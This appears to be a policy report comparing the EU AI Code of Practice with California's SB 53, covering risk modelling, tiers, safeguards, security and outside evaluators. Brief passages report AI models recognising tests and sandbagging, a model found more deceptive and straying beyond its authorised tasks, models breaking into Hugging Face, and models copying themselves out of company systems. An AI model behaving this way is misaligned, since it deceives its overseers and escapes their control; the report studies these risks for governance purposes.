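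*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) criticises the compulsory risks as largely traditional AI-safety concerns that hardly refer to fundamental rights, except to a limited extent under harmful manipulation. A signatory therefore analyses discrimination or privacy in depth only if it first decides that its model poses a systemic risk of that kind. The Act limited the drafters' choice, though. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who chaired the drafting describe the link to the most advanced capabilities as the core of the Act's definition of systemic risk. Bias fits that definition badly because it is also a serious problem in far weaker models.

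SB 53 requires no open search. A developer can confine its framework to the risks in the statutory definition.

### Company A's model and the cyber risk

If Company A, the larger of the two hypothetical developers, signs the Code, it must take the following steps for every systemic risk it has identified. The steps may overlap, and the company may have to return to earlier ones.

Cyber offence is compulsory, so identifying it takes no time. Company A must then write scenarios showing how the harm could come about. It writes two:

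1. A ransomware gang uses the model to break into a group of hospitals.
2. A customer gives an agent built on the model wide access to its network, and the agent attacks outside systems on its own initiative.

Measure 2.2 requires only an "appropriate" number of scenarios at an appropriate level of detail, so a company could write two or twenty.

Company A then gathers information that doesn't depend on its own model. Measure 3.1 suggests literature reviews, incident databases, forecasts, interviews with experts or ordinary people, and comparisons with rival models. The company interviews people who help hospitals recover from ransomware. They report that gangs often get into one computer but fail to reach the rest of the network.

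This finding should shape the tests, because Measure 3.2 requires the company to use outside information in designing its evaluations. Company A could build a simulated hospital network and see how far the model gets. It could also run a human uplift study, in which some novices attempt the task with the model's help and others without it. It must also include open-ended testing, in which testers explore the model without a fixed list of questions and look for abilities nobody predicted. According to *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), the Code requires evaluations that target specific risks, with scenarios to characterise them. On that reading, a company that ran only a standard set of hacking puzzles would fall short.

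The next step is risk modelling, which the Code defines as specifying the pathways by which a risk might become real. Company A divides the hospital attack into five stages, from getting in to collecting the ransom. It then estimates the probability and severity of the harm, as Measure 3.4 requires. Suppose it uses these figures:

| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted attacks a year | 20 | 40 |
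| Chance of success at each stage | 50% | 70% |
| Chance of completing all five stages | 3.1% | 16.8% |
| Damage from a completed attack | €50 million | €50 million |
| Expected damage a year | €31 million | €336 million |

Without the model, the chance of completing the attack is 0.5⁵, and expected damage is the number of attempts times that chance times the damage from a successful attack. The model raises the success rate at each stage from 50% to 70%, and these improvements multiply across the five stages. Together with the doubling of attempts, they make the expected damage nearly eleven times larger.

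This is a simple version of a scenario-based method that Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, their account of a workshop with 22 experts. The full method replaces each single figure with a range of values, then draws from those ranges many times to produce a spread of results.

Company A must continue to monitor the model from release until it withdraws the model from the market. It could collect reports from users, search known malware for signs of the model's involvement or offer rewards to people who find flaws. If it sells its own coding assistant built on the model, it has to monitor the model's behaviour there too. It must also give independent external evaluators free access to the model, unless an exemption applies.

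### Standards for the tests

Under Appendix 3, the evaluations in a full assessment must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

Internal validity means that a result is accurate for the test the company ran. The Code gives a large enough sample as one example of how to show this. If Company A's model solves three tasks out of ten, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 11% to 60%. Thirty successes out of a hundred would narrow the interval to about 22% to 40%. The Code's other examples include keeping test questions out of the training data, repeating the tests under different conditions and reading the model's attempts.

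An evaluation has external validity if its result is a reasonable guide to what the model would do outside the test. This has become harder to achieve because, as Bengio and colleagues found, models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, its developer learns little about how it will behave with customers. For this reason, the Code requires methods that minimise the risk of deception during evaluations, including deliberate underperformance (sandbagging).

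Reproducibility means that someone else can get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. Of the three, it gives a regulator the most to check. A company can show it by securely giving the AI Office enough of its test data and code, or by having independent third parties repeat the work. These are the Code's examples, and the company can choose another way.

The Code also sets a minimum for elicitation, the technical work of getting a model to perform at its full ability. Company A's elicitation must at least match what the relevant misusers could achieve. In the hospital scenario, that means giving the model the tools and prompts that a capable ransomware gang would use, and perhaps training it further to remove its refusals. The testing must also match how Company A expects customers to use the model. If customers will connect it to a web browser and a code editor, Company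 A must test it with similar tools, not only in a chat window.

Evaluators need both technical skill and knowledge of the risk. The Code's examples of suitable qualifications include a relevant PhD, a published evaluation method or three years of work in the field. Evaluators also need adequate computing power, engineers who can find broken tests, and access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They need enough time to design or adapt tests, debug and run them, and analyse the results. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.

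The AI Office can easily check some parts of a company's testing. Dates show whether testers had four working weeks, and staff lists show whether the biology team included anyone trained in biology. Elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full abilities, is much harder to check, because a low score can mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers didn't try hard enough. The Code asks companies to consider the historical accuracy of similar assessments when they allow for error, which should count against a company whose past scores proved too low.

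### What SB 53 would require of Company A

SB 53 has no equivalent of the Code's procedure. The table shows what Company A would owe under California's law at each stage.

| Step in the Code | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|
| Identify risks | Describe in the framework how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk |
| Write scenarios | Nothing specific |
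| Gather outside information | Nothing specific, although the framework must cover how the company incorporates standards and industry best practice |
| Evaluate the model | Carry out the assessments its framework describes, and publish summaries of them and their results |
| Model the risk and estimate its probability and severity | Nothing specific |
| Monitor after release | Describe how it identifies critical safety incidents, and report any it discovers |

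The law sets no standard for the quality of the tests, so a two-day test with ten questions would be enough if that was all Company A's framework promised.

Company A could also leave the ransomware gang out of its California assessment. People run that attack, so it probably falls outside the definition of catastrophic risk. The agent that attacks outside systems by itself would meet the definition if the company could foresee harm above the threshold.

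SB 53 can still make the EU's steps binding in California. If Company A described its ransomware scenarios, uplift studies and 20-day testing period in its published framework, it would have to carry them out. It could later remove them by amending the framework and publishing its reasons. A signatory to the Code couldn't drop them as easily, because it would still need a full assessment that met Appendix 3.

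### Models similar to an older one

The Code reduces some duties for a "similarly safe or safer" model, which is one that a company can show is no riskier than an existing "safe reference model". The company makes this comparison separately for each systemic risk, so a model can qualify for cyber offence but not for biological weapons.

Siméon Campos, who works on AI risk management, explained the purpose in a talk, *The EU Code of Practice*. A developer might release large, medium and small models together, as Anthropic does with Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the developer has shown that the largest is safe and gives the others similar safeguards, testing all three equally thoroughly would add little.

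Suppose Company A has fully assessed its main model and wants to release a small model and a coding model. It runs three lightweight cyber benchmarks on each.

| Benchmark | Main model (reference) | Small model | Coding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding software vulnerabilities | 60% | 48% | 59% |
| Writing code that exploits them | 35% | 35.2% | 44% |
| Attacking a simulated network | 20% | 11% | 18% |

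The small model passes if 0.2 points is a negligible margin of error. The coding model almost certainly fails, because all its scores must be equal to or lower than the reference model's and it is nine points ahead on one benchmark. Its average is barely above the reference model's, but the Code doesn't let companies average the scores. Companies may disregard a minor increase in capability that doesn't materially increase the risk, but nine points would be hard to describe as minor.

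Besides meeting the benchmark condition, the company must foresee no materially different risk scenario for the new model and know of no difference in design, tools or safeguards that could materially raise the risk. The small model might fail this test if Company A planned to publish its weights, because anyone could then train away its refusals.

A model that qualifies still goes through the main assessment. The exemption mostly removes outside scrutiny, because the company doesn't have to commission independent external evaluations for that risk or give outside evaluators free access after release. A model must also have this status to be exempt from regular report updates and published summaries. If the reference model stops qualifying as safe, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

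A model can serve as the reference if it has completed the Code's full assessment, its risks were found acceptable, and the AI Office has received its Model Report. A model that was on the market before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025 can also be the reference, even if it never went through that process. In either case, the company must know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards, and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

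This concession to older models should matter less over time, because a company can rely on an older model only when its new model is no more capable, and developers at the frontier are trying to build better ones. The concession is also of limited help to Company B, the smaller hypothetical developer. Its model may be weaker than many that were on sale in early 2025, but the Code assumes sufficient knowledge only of a company's own models and of those whose weights and other necessary information it has. For any other model, Company B would have to show that it knew enough.

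Small increases could be a more lasting problem. If each new model became the reference for the next and scored one point higher, the tenth would be ten points above the original without any of them having needed an independent external evaluation. The Code doesn't expressly prevent this, although the AI Office could object that the combined increase was material.

### "Appropriate" and "state of the art"

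Most of the Code's requirements use one of two standards, "appropriate" or "state of the art". Scenarios and monitoring must be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Best practice is what the providers of these models accept as best, so the industry partly sets this standard itself. Evaluations, elicitation, risk modelling and risk estimation must meet the more demanding state of the art.

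Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* that neither the AI Act nor the Code specifies how to decide what counts as state of the art, or how to settle competing claims. They argue that developers' practice alone can't determine it and that the wider community of researchers, civil society and independent experts should establish it through scientific debate. This fits the Code's glossary, which places the state of the art beyond best practice. If developers' practice alone set the standard, a few leading developers could keep it low by all using the same weak method.

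One proposal is to test each candidate method for availability (companies can actually use it), proportionality (its benefits justify its burden) and verifiability (outsiders can check it). An uplift study with novices would probably pass all three tests for Company A. A mathematical proof that the model will never help a hacker would fail the availability test, because nobody knows how to produce one.

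Companies still have discretion over how they express their estimate of risk. Measure 3.4 allows numbers or words, and one of its examples is a score such as "moderate". Company A could therefore report either €336 million a year in expected damage or "moderate". A regulator could check the assumptions behind the figure against real attacks, but no event could show that "moderate" was wrong. Even to report "moderate", the company must use a state-of-the-art method, justify the result in the Model Report, and compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities.

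*Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) criticises the Code for giving too little guidance on turning its requirements into a working risk management system. But CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the Code's measures went far beyond industry practice when the Code came out. Both can be right, since a company may have to do many new things without knowing how well it must do them.

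### The limits of risk modelling

Jackson and colleagues concluded that there is currently no consensus on what state-of-the-art risk modelling is, and that the Code requires such methods without defining them. They concentrated on cyberattacks, weapons and some kinds of loss of control.

Part of the problem is that benchmarks indicate whether a model has a capability, but not how likely anyone is to use it or how much harm would follow. Incident records rarely show what the AI contributed. Few experts know both a field such as virology and how AI systems work in practice, and some researchers have tried using language models instead. Jackson and colleagues warn that this can be circular, because the systems making the estimates resemble the ones being assessed.

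In Company A's hospital calculation, the expected damage would be about €156 million a year if the model raised the success rate at each stage to 60% instead of 70%, and €655 million if it raised the rate to 80%. The company would need very good evidence to tell these success rates apart, and they could lead to different decisions about release.

The calculation also treats the stages as independent, as most current risk models do. Jackson and colleagues think this is rarely justified, because a model that is good at one stage of an attack is likely to be good at the others. If Company A thinks 60% and 80% are equally likely, and that the correct figure applies to all five stages, the expected damage is €405 million, not the €336 million it gets by using 70% throughout. Modelling the links between stages soon becomes unwieldy, because five stages have ten possible pairs and ten stages have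 45.

Existing estimates may also be too low overall, because a company can model only some of the ways harm could happen. The workshop participants therefore thought many current methods produce something like a lower bound. This is a particular problem under the Code, because a company deciding whether a risk is acceptable needs to know how bad it could be. The participants thought lower bounds were more useful for comparing safeguards or finding the most important pathways to harm.

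Researchers also can't check the models against outcomes, as insurers can check flood models against flood records, because the catastrophes haven't happened and the assessment is meant to prevent them. Loss of control is especially difficult because it has no clear historical precedents. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model separately, for example by comparing its assumptions with the results of uplift studies. They also favour building several models with different assumptions, since agreement between them would justify more confidence and disagreement would show which assumptions matter most.

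There is a good case for the Code's flexible wording. If the drafters had required a particular benchmark in July 2025, companies might still be running it after models had learned to solve nearly every task. Requiring a numerical estimate could also have encouraged false precision, because a detailed risk model built on poor data can look more reliable than it is. The Future Society (2026), a think tank that co-published the memo by Eder and colleagues, says terms like "state of the art" let expectations evolve without constant formal revision. The drafting chairs recommended reviewing the Code regularly, for example every two years, but a developer may release several generations of models in that time.

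Flexible wording works only if someone keeps deciding what it currently requires. The chairs wanted the AI Office to issue guidance continuously. The Future Society wants the AI Office to assess new methods, with help from its Scientific Panel if needed. The office would also keep a register of the methods that count as state of the art, with restricted access to sensitive details. The register would let Company A know before testing whether its five-stage calculation was good enough, and the AI Office could hold its competitors to the same standard.

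## Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

Under Commitment 4 of the final Code published by the European Commission, a signatory may proceed with a model only if it has determined that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. SB 53 requires a large developer to explain how it reviews the evidence about a model's risks before release, but it doesn't forbid the release of any model.

The EU condition is weaker than it sounds, because each company writes its own definition of acceptable risk. How much the condition adds depends largely on whether the AI Office challenges bad definitions.

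### From tiers to a decision

A signatory puts its criteria in its safety framework and applies them to each model. Measures 4.1 and 4.2 amount to five steps:

1. Define risk tiers for each systemic risk it has identified. The tiers must be measurable and describe what a model can do, and at least one must lie beyond the model's current level.
2. Explain how it will use the tiers to judge each risk and the overall risk from the model, and justify why this ensures that both are acceptable.
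3. Apply the tiers with a safety margin. The margin must allow for abilities that improve after the assessment, tests that understated them, and safeguards that attackers get round.
4. Go ahead only if each risk and the overall risk are acceptable.
5. Otherwise withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment from the beginning.

Tiers are compulsory for the four specified risks. For any other risk, such as a threat to privacy, the company may use different criteria if tiers don't suit that risk. The Code also requires the company to judge the overall risk, which matters because a model can be just below the next tier for hacking, weapons and manipulation at once. It doesn't explain how to add up such different harms.

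A company can still release a model that has reached a tier. Its framework must describe the safeguards needed at that tier, so the company would normally add them and check that they reduce the risk. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a template framework that draws on both the Code and SB 53. Under the template, the company compares its results with its tiers and then judges whether its safeguards are effective enough for the risk it has measured.

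Measure 4.2 covers development and use as well as release. A company that found the risk unacceptable halfway through training would have to deal with it before continuing. It must also act if it can reasonably foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable. But recalling a model only works while the company controls the copies, which it no longer does once it has published the weights.

### Two companies with the same score

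In this invented example, Company A and a rival each run the same 100 hacking tasks on a new model, and both models complete 42. Both companies add 10 points in case their tests understate what the model can do. Company A has set its next cyber tier at 50% and the rival at 70%.

| | Company A | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Measured success | 42% | 42% |
| Safety margin | 10 points | 10 points |
| Figure used for the decision | 52% | 52% |
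| Tier threshold | 50% | 70% |
| Does the tier count as reached? | Yes | No |

Company A must now apply the safeguards for that tier. Its framework might require it to limit the model's hacking features to vetted security firms and to monitor users for signs of an attack. The rival can release an equally capable model with its existing safeguards. Both companies could be following the Code, which sets no number for the threshold or the margin.

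Chance alone could also use up nearly all of the 10-point margin. With 42 successes in 100 tasks, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 33% to 52%, which leaves almost no room for the effects of poor prompting or of new tools that appear after release. With 1,000 tasks and the same success rate, the interval would narrow to between 39% and 45%, leaving about seven points.

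A company can also check its safety margin against how much its past tests underestimated its models. Suppose outsiders later got Company A's last three models to score 4, 9 and 14 points higher than they had in the company's own tests. A 10-point margin would have been too small for the third.

A 70% threshold would be reasonable if, for example, the rival had run a study in which novices using a model that scored 60% did no better at attacking a realistic network than novices working alone. In that case, Company A might be too cautious. But the rival might instead have picked 70% because it expected its model to score in the forties. A company could also get a convenient result by choosing harder tasks, which would lower the model's score without making it any safer.

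The Code deals with this by requiring the rival to justify in its framework how its tiers ensure that the risk is acceptable. The framework also has to be state-of-the-art. The AI Office holds both frameworks and can ask why they differ. If it finds the answer inadequate, the Commission can ultimately order the rival to reduce the risk.

Company A faces the same problem after it adds safeguards. In the hospital example, it estimated that ransomware would cause €31 million of damage a year without its model and €336 million with it. If the safeguards hold the gangs' success rate at each of the five stages to 52%, and the gangs still make 40 attempts a year, expected damage falls to €76 million, still more than twice the figure without the model. The Code doesn't specify whether the extra €45 million a year is acceptable, or how to weigh it against the model's benefits.

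### What California requires before release

SB 53 covers this decision in a few lines. According to AGORA's copy of the statute, a large developer must describe in its framework how it defines thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, and reviews both "as part of the decision to deploy". Tiered thresholds are optional. The law doesn't require a safety margin or a threshold that the model has yet to reach, and it doesn't specify what a developer must do when a model crosses a threshold.

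These descriptions have some force because a developer must follow its framework. If Company A publishes its 50% threshold and promises not to release a model above it without certain safeguards, breaking the promise would break the law. But Company A can change the promise, and a developer has 30 days to publish a material change and its justification. On one reading of the statute, Company A could therefore raise the threshold to 70%, release the model a week later and publish its reasons two weeks after that. A signatory could make the same change, but the AI Office would see it and the framework would still have to be state-of-the-art.

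Under SB 53, a developer that had made no commitments about release could publish a summary concluding that its model posed a catastrophic risk and release the model the same day without breaking the law. It could still be sued if someone was harmed, and it would presumably get bad press. The Legislature wrote in its findings that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but no later section requires developers to do so.

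### Release bars that US legislators dropped

The California Legislature passed a much stronger rule, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). It would have barred developers from releasing a covered model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The ban would also have covered internal use, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance.

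SB 1047 itself set a standard of reasonable care, so a court could have found a developer in breach even if it had followed its own safety protocol. In judging whether the developer had taken reasonable care, the court would have considered how its protocol compared with those of developers with similarly powerful models.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He also thought it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. He didn't single out the release bar, and he wrote that California needed safety protocols and enforceable consequences for bad actors. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept a compute threshold like the one he had criticised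 but left out the release bar.

In New York, a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models got as far as the governor's signature. The original text, quoted in Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The act defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from specified causes.

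Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on condition that legislators would amend it, and the amended version dropped the prohibition, according to the law firm Cooley's alert *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York thereby gave up the duties to put safeguards in place and to hold a model back until then. Michael Atleson, a lawyer at DLA Piper, had called these duties "fundamentally different" from a duty to describe risks in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

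### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had its own version of the EU condition before either law existed. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, implied that the company would stop training or releasing a model if it couldn't keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic removed that language in version 3.0 on 24 February 2026.

The old promise was always conditional. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI commentary by Williams and Freund, describes an escape clause that would have let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. The new policy keeps the safeguards already in place and turns most of the stronger ones into recommendations for the whole industry. It also adds public risk reports every three to six months and a list of non-binding safety goals.

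Anthropic (2026) said its thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The company added that governments had been slow to act and that one developer alone might be unable to implement some of the safeguards it had envisaged. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

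SB 53 probably required nothing of Anthropic here. The pause commitment was in a voluntary policy that the statute didn't make binding, because the company meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. If the commitment had been in that framework, Anthropic would have had to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. It published both on the day of the change anyway.

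The Code didn't prevent the change, but it limits the change's effect in Europe. As a signatory, Anthropic is still committed not to proceed with a model whose systemic risks it finds unacceptable, and the Code has no exception for companies whose competitors are less careful. Anthropic could try to account for competition in its criteria, for example by counting only the risk that its model adds to what rival models already make possible. The AI Office would then have to decide whether those criteria still ensured acceptable risk.

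Under the Code, a proper safety margin should usually lead a company to assume that its model has reached a tier if it can't tell. Anthropic says it did this under the old policy by adding the relevant safeguards when it was unsure.

Another of Anthropic's arguments applies to the Code as much as to the old policy. Williams and Freund explain that the company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher threshold, because reaching one would have triggered costly safeguards or even a pause. A signatory to the Code has the same incentive, because it defines its own risk tiers and runs most of its own tests. The AI Office has the right to see the test results, which partly addresses this problem.

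Opinions on the change differ, and some people have changed their minds. Williams and Freund were at first mostly worried that Anthropic would now be more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after a closer look, mainly because they thought the risk reports and published safety goals helped make up for the loss, and because they preferred honesty about constraints to promises the company wouldn't keep.

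Neither law appears to have caused the decision. Anthropic's reasons concerned its tests, its rivals and the lack of government action, and the AI Office had no enforcement powers until August. But the laws seem to have kept some subjects in Anthropic's official documents. Version 3.0 of the voluntary policy dropped the references to cyber operations and to radiological and nuclear weapons. The framework that Anthropic published for SB 53 covers all three, and the definitions in the Code and SB 53 would make them hard to leave out.

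### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had to make two release decisions in the summer and autumn of 2026, the first about GPT-6 Astra. In August the company announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, a tier in its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI acted before it was sure that the model had reached the tier, much like the Code's safety margin is meant to make companies do.

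OpenAI released the model in early September anyway. It was the first model the company had placed in the critical tier, meaning it can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Reaching the tier delayed the release and led to more testing. The Code would also allow release if OpenAI could justify the remaining risk.

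Its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was planned for release in October, but OpenAI shelved the release after internal tests, Reuters reported on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

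These faults bear on loss of control, one of the risks the Code requires companies to assess. If OpenAI had found that risk unacceptable, Measure 4.2 would have barred release, further development and internal use until the company had dealt with the problem. But OpenAI's public explanation referred to company standards, which may be stricter than its legal criteria.

The Code doesn't guarantee that a company would reach the same conclusion about a similar model. Companies must define tiers by capability and may also include propensities, meaning how a model tends to behave. If a company's loss-of-control tiers covered only capabilities, a more deceptive model might not reach a new tier. The company would still have to consider the evidence of deception when judging the risk, but it could more easily dismiss that evidence.

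Under SB 53, OpenAI could have released such a model along with a summary of the poor results, unless its published framework ruled out the release.

The Code may have added some pressure, since the AI Office's enforcement powers were eight weeks old and OpenAI would have had to justify the release in a Model Report. OpenAI also had good reason to be careful because its models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, earlier that summer, and it didn't find out for a week, according to Fortune (2026). It then paused certain training for two weeks and held back some larger runs for longer while it set stricter requirements. It restarted a large run on 28 August.

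Anthropic said in the same month that its precautions were sufficient and it had no reason to slow its work, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies had signed the Code and fell under SB 53, so the difference between them probably came from their own judgement and circumstances.

### Safeguards that work under attack

When a company relies on safeguards to make a risk acceptable, Measure 5.1 of the Code requires them to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", for example when users word requests to get around refusals (jailbreaking) or retrain the model to remove them. The company must also take its release strategy into account. For example, a filter that checks every request can protect a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but if anyone can download the model's weights, users can run it without the filter.

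The Code lists possible safeguards without requiring any particular one:

- removing dangerous material from the training data
- filtering what users send and what the model returns
- training the model to refuse certain requests
- giving access to vetted users first and widening it gradually

Testing against determined attackers matters because a safeguard that usually works may still fail against someone who keeps trying. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of attempts to get help with an attack, and each attempt is independent. Someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once, and after 300 tries the chance is 95%. A company that suspends accounts after a few blocked requests would be much better protected than one with the same filter and no suspensions.

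Appendix 3.3 requires state-of-the-art tests of whether the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has bypassed them, and how likely they are to become less effective. The more a company relies on a safeguard to judge the risk acceptable, the more thoroughly it must test it. OpenAI, for example, retested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing and used automated systems to look for new ones.

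The Code sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently robust", so the AI Office has to judge from the company's test results and its account of each safeguard's limitations, both of which belong in the Model Report. SB 53 has no robustness standard, so a filter that fails one time in ten would be lawful if the company had not committed to a lower failure rate in its framework.

### Ten professionals and a million euros

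Safeguards on a model do little good if someone steals it and removes them. Commitment 6 of the Code therefore requires each signatory to set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to keep out. These must include outside groups roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. In this scenario, the attackers already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company.

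The company must also protect itself against insiders. The definition includes disgruntled employees, industrial spies, and AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems.

Appendix 4 describes how to meet the goal. It pairs each objective with default measures, including these:

| Objective | Default measure |
|---|---|
| Keep track of every copy of the weights | A secure register of all devices and locations that store them |
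| Make stolen copies unreadable | Encryption of at least 256 bits, with the keys on a dedicated security chip |
| Prevent unnecessary access | Explicit authorisation for each person and program, checked at least every six months |
| Stop a model copying itself out | Isolated environments for running the model and its code |
| Reduce the risk from staff | Background checks and periodic integrity tests |
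| Notice intruders | Detection software on all networks and devices, and a team to respond to alerts |

A company may replace a default measure with another that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the replacement in its Model Report. It can also introduce the measures in stages as a model becomes more capable.

An inspector could verify most of this by checking that the register exists and using access logs to see when someone last reviewed the authorisations. A company could also test the goal itself by hiring about ten people to spend four months trying to break in, since a budget of €1 million would cover €25,000 per person per month. The Code requires frequent practice attacks "as appropriate", but doesn't require one on that scale.

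A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights are already public, since a thief could download the better one. This could spare Company B, the smaller hypothetical developer, a large expense. The exemption will cover more models as public models improve. A company that relies on it has to be right that the public model is more capable than its own.

The Code's minimum security standard is well below what some experts think the most capable models need. The think tank RAND has defined a scale of security levels, and Williams and Freund describe its Level 4 as protection against theft by state-level attackers. In February, Anthropic moved that level from its own commitments to its industry recommendations. It also quoted RAND's judgement that Level 5, which is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable institutions, is "currently not possible".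 The Code mentions RAND's report only as an example of relevant guidance. But signatories must protect against "other expected threat actors", given what their models can do, so the AI Office could argue that a company with a very capable model should expect attacks by foreign intelligence services.

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" from insiders and outsiders, and to follow them. It doesn't specify how strong an attacker those practices must withstand, so a developer could describe ordinary office security and comply. SB 1047, the vetoed bill, would have required reasonable protection against "advanced persistent threats", meaning well-resourced and highly skilled attackers, who are arguably tougher opponents than the Code's ten professionals.

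## Bringing in independent evaluators

Because a company has an interest in favorable test results, the Code requires a signatory to have independent evaluators test its model before release. After release, the signatory must also let independent evaluators use the model free of charge to look for risks that the earlier tests missed. SB 53 requires a large developer to explain how it uses third parties, but doesn't require it to use any.

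### Tests before release

Appendix 3.5 of the final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires a separate outside evaluation for each systemic risk, in addition to the company's own. Company A, the larger of the two hypothetical developers, would need outsiders to test for all four compulsory risks and any others it had identified. Few organisations know enough about both pathogens and power grids, so Company A would probably have to hire several.

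The Code treats evaluators as independent if they have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and reach their conclusions free from its control. It doesn't specify how much money creates dependence. A laboratory with a €10 million budget could lose a €400,000 contract with the company and carry on, but one with a €500,000 budget might hesitate to report unfavourable findings.

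Evaluators also need significant expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and proper information security. If they need confidential information, they must agree to protect it. The company must give them the same kinds of support as its own testers, including access to the model version with the fewest safeguards and, for most risks, at least 20 business days to test. Where appropriate, they should also get the model's reasoning traces (the text a model writes while working through a problem), its internal calculations, the system prompt, relevant training data and past test results.

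The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs or the model's answers without the evaluators' permission. Otherwise it could learn the questions and train its next model to answer them well.

Independent evaluators can't veto a release. If Company A's own hacking tests gave a score of 42% and an outside laboratory got 55% from the same model, the company would have to take both results into account, but it would still make the decision. Its Model Report must explain whether and how the evaluators' input informed that decision, why it chose them, and what access and resources they had. Alternatively, it can arrange for the evaluators to send the AI Office their own account of their access, which would be better evidence because a company is unlikely to report that it gave its testers too little time.

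The Model Report must also include "any available reports" from the evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows. The Code doesn't expressly require evaluators to write a report, so a company could commission tests and receive only scores. Those scores should still reach the AI Office, because the Model Report must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks.

### Releasing a model without an outside test

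The Code allows two exceptions. The first is for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than an older one. The second is for a company that looked for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. The company must have started looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified.

A call open for 20 business days followed by 20 business days of testing takes eight weeks, not counting the time needed to choose among the applicants, agree contracts and run security checks. Company A would therefore have to start its search at least two or three months before release, possibly while still training the model.

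A company could abuse this exception by offering a low fee or an impossible schedule and then reporting that nobody suitable had applied. But the company must justify its use of the exception in the Model Report, and the AI Office can check a search more easily than most parts of a risk assessment. It can ask when the call opened, what the company offered, who applied and why the company rejected them.

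A company that uses the second exception must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. For example, a company's model might solve 36% of a set of hacking tasks, with a usual safety margin of 10 points and a next risk tier that starts at 50%. The usual margin brings the figure to 46%, which is below the tier. Adding five points for the missing outside test brings it to 51%, so the company must apply the next tier's safeguards. The Code doesn't set the size of this adjustment, so another company could add half a point and release the same model without those safeguards. It would then be up to the AI Office to object that half a point was too little.

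Small and mid-sized companies can ask the AI Office for help meeting these requirements, and it may provide support or resources. This help could matter a great deal to Company B, the smaller hypothetical developer, which earns $200 million a year but would need evaluators for the same four compulsory risks as Company A.

### Free access after release

Measure 3.5 creates a separate duty once the model is on the market. The company must give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to:

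- the most capable version on the market with regard to the risk in question
- that version's reasoning traces, if available
- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, along with its reasoning traces if available

The last version shows what an attacker might get from the model after breaking through its safeguards. If the public version refuses nearly every request for help with a pathogen, outsiders who can test only that version will learn little about the model's knowledge of biology. Reasoning traces can show, for example, that a model behaved well because it noticed it was being tested.

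The company chooses the evaluators, but it must publish its criteria for assessing applications. It can give fewer people access to the version of the model without safeguards, and on stricter terms. An applicant who met the published criteria and was turned away could complain to the AI Office. A company that admitted only two evaluators would be harder to challenge, since the Code doesn't define an adequate number.

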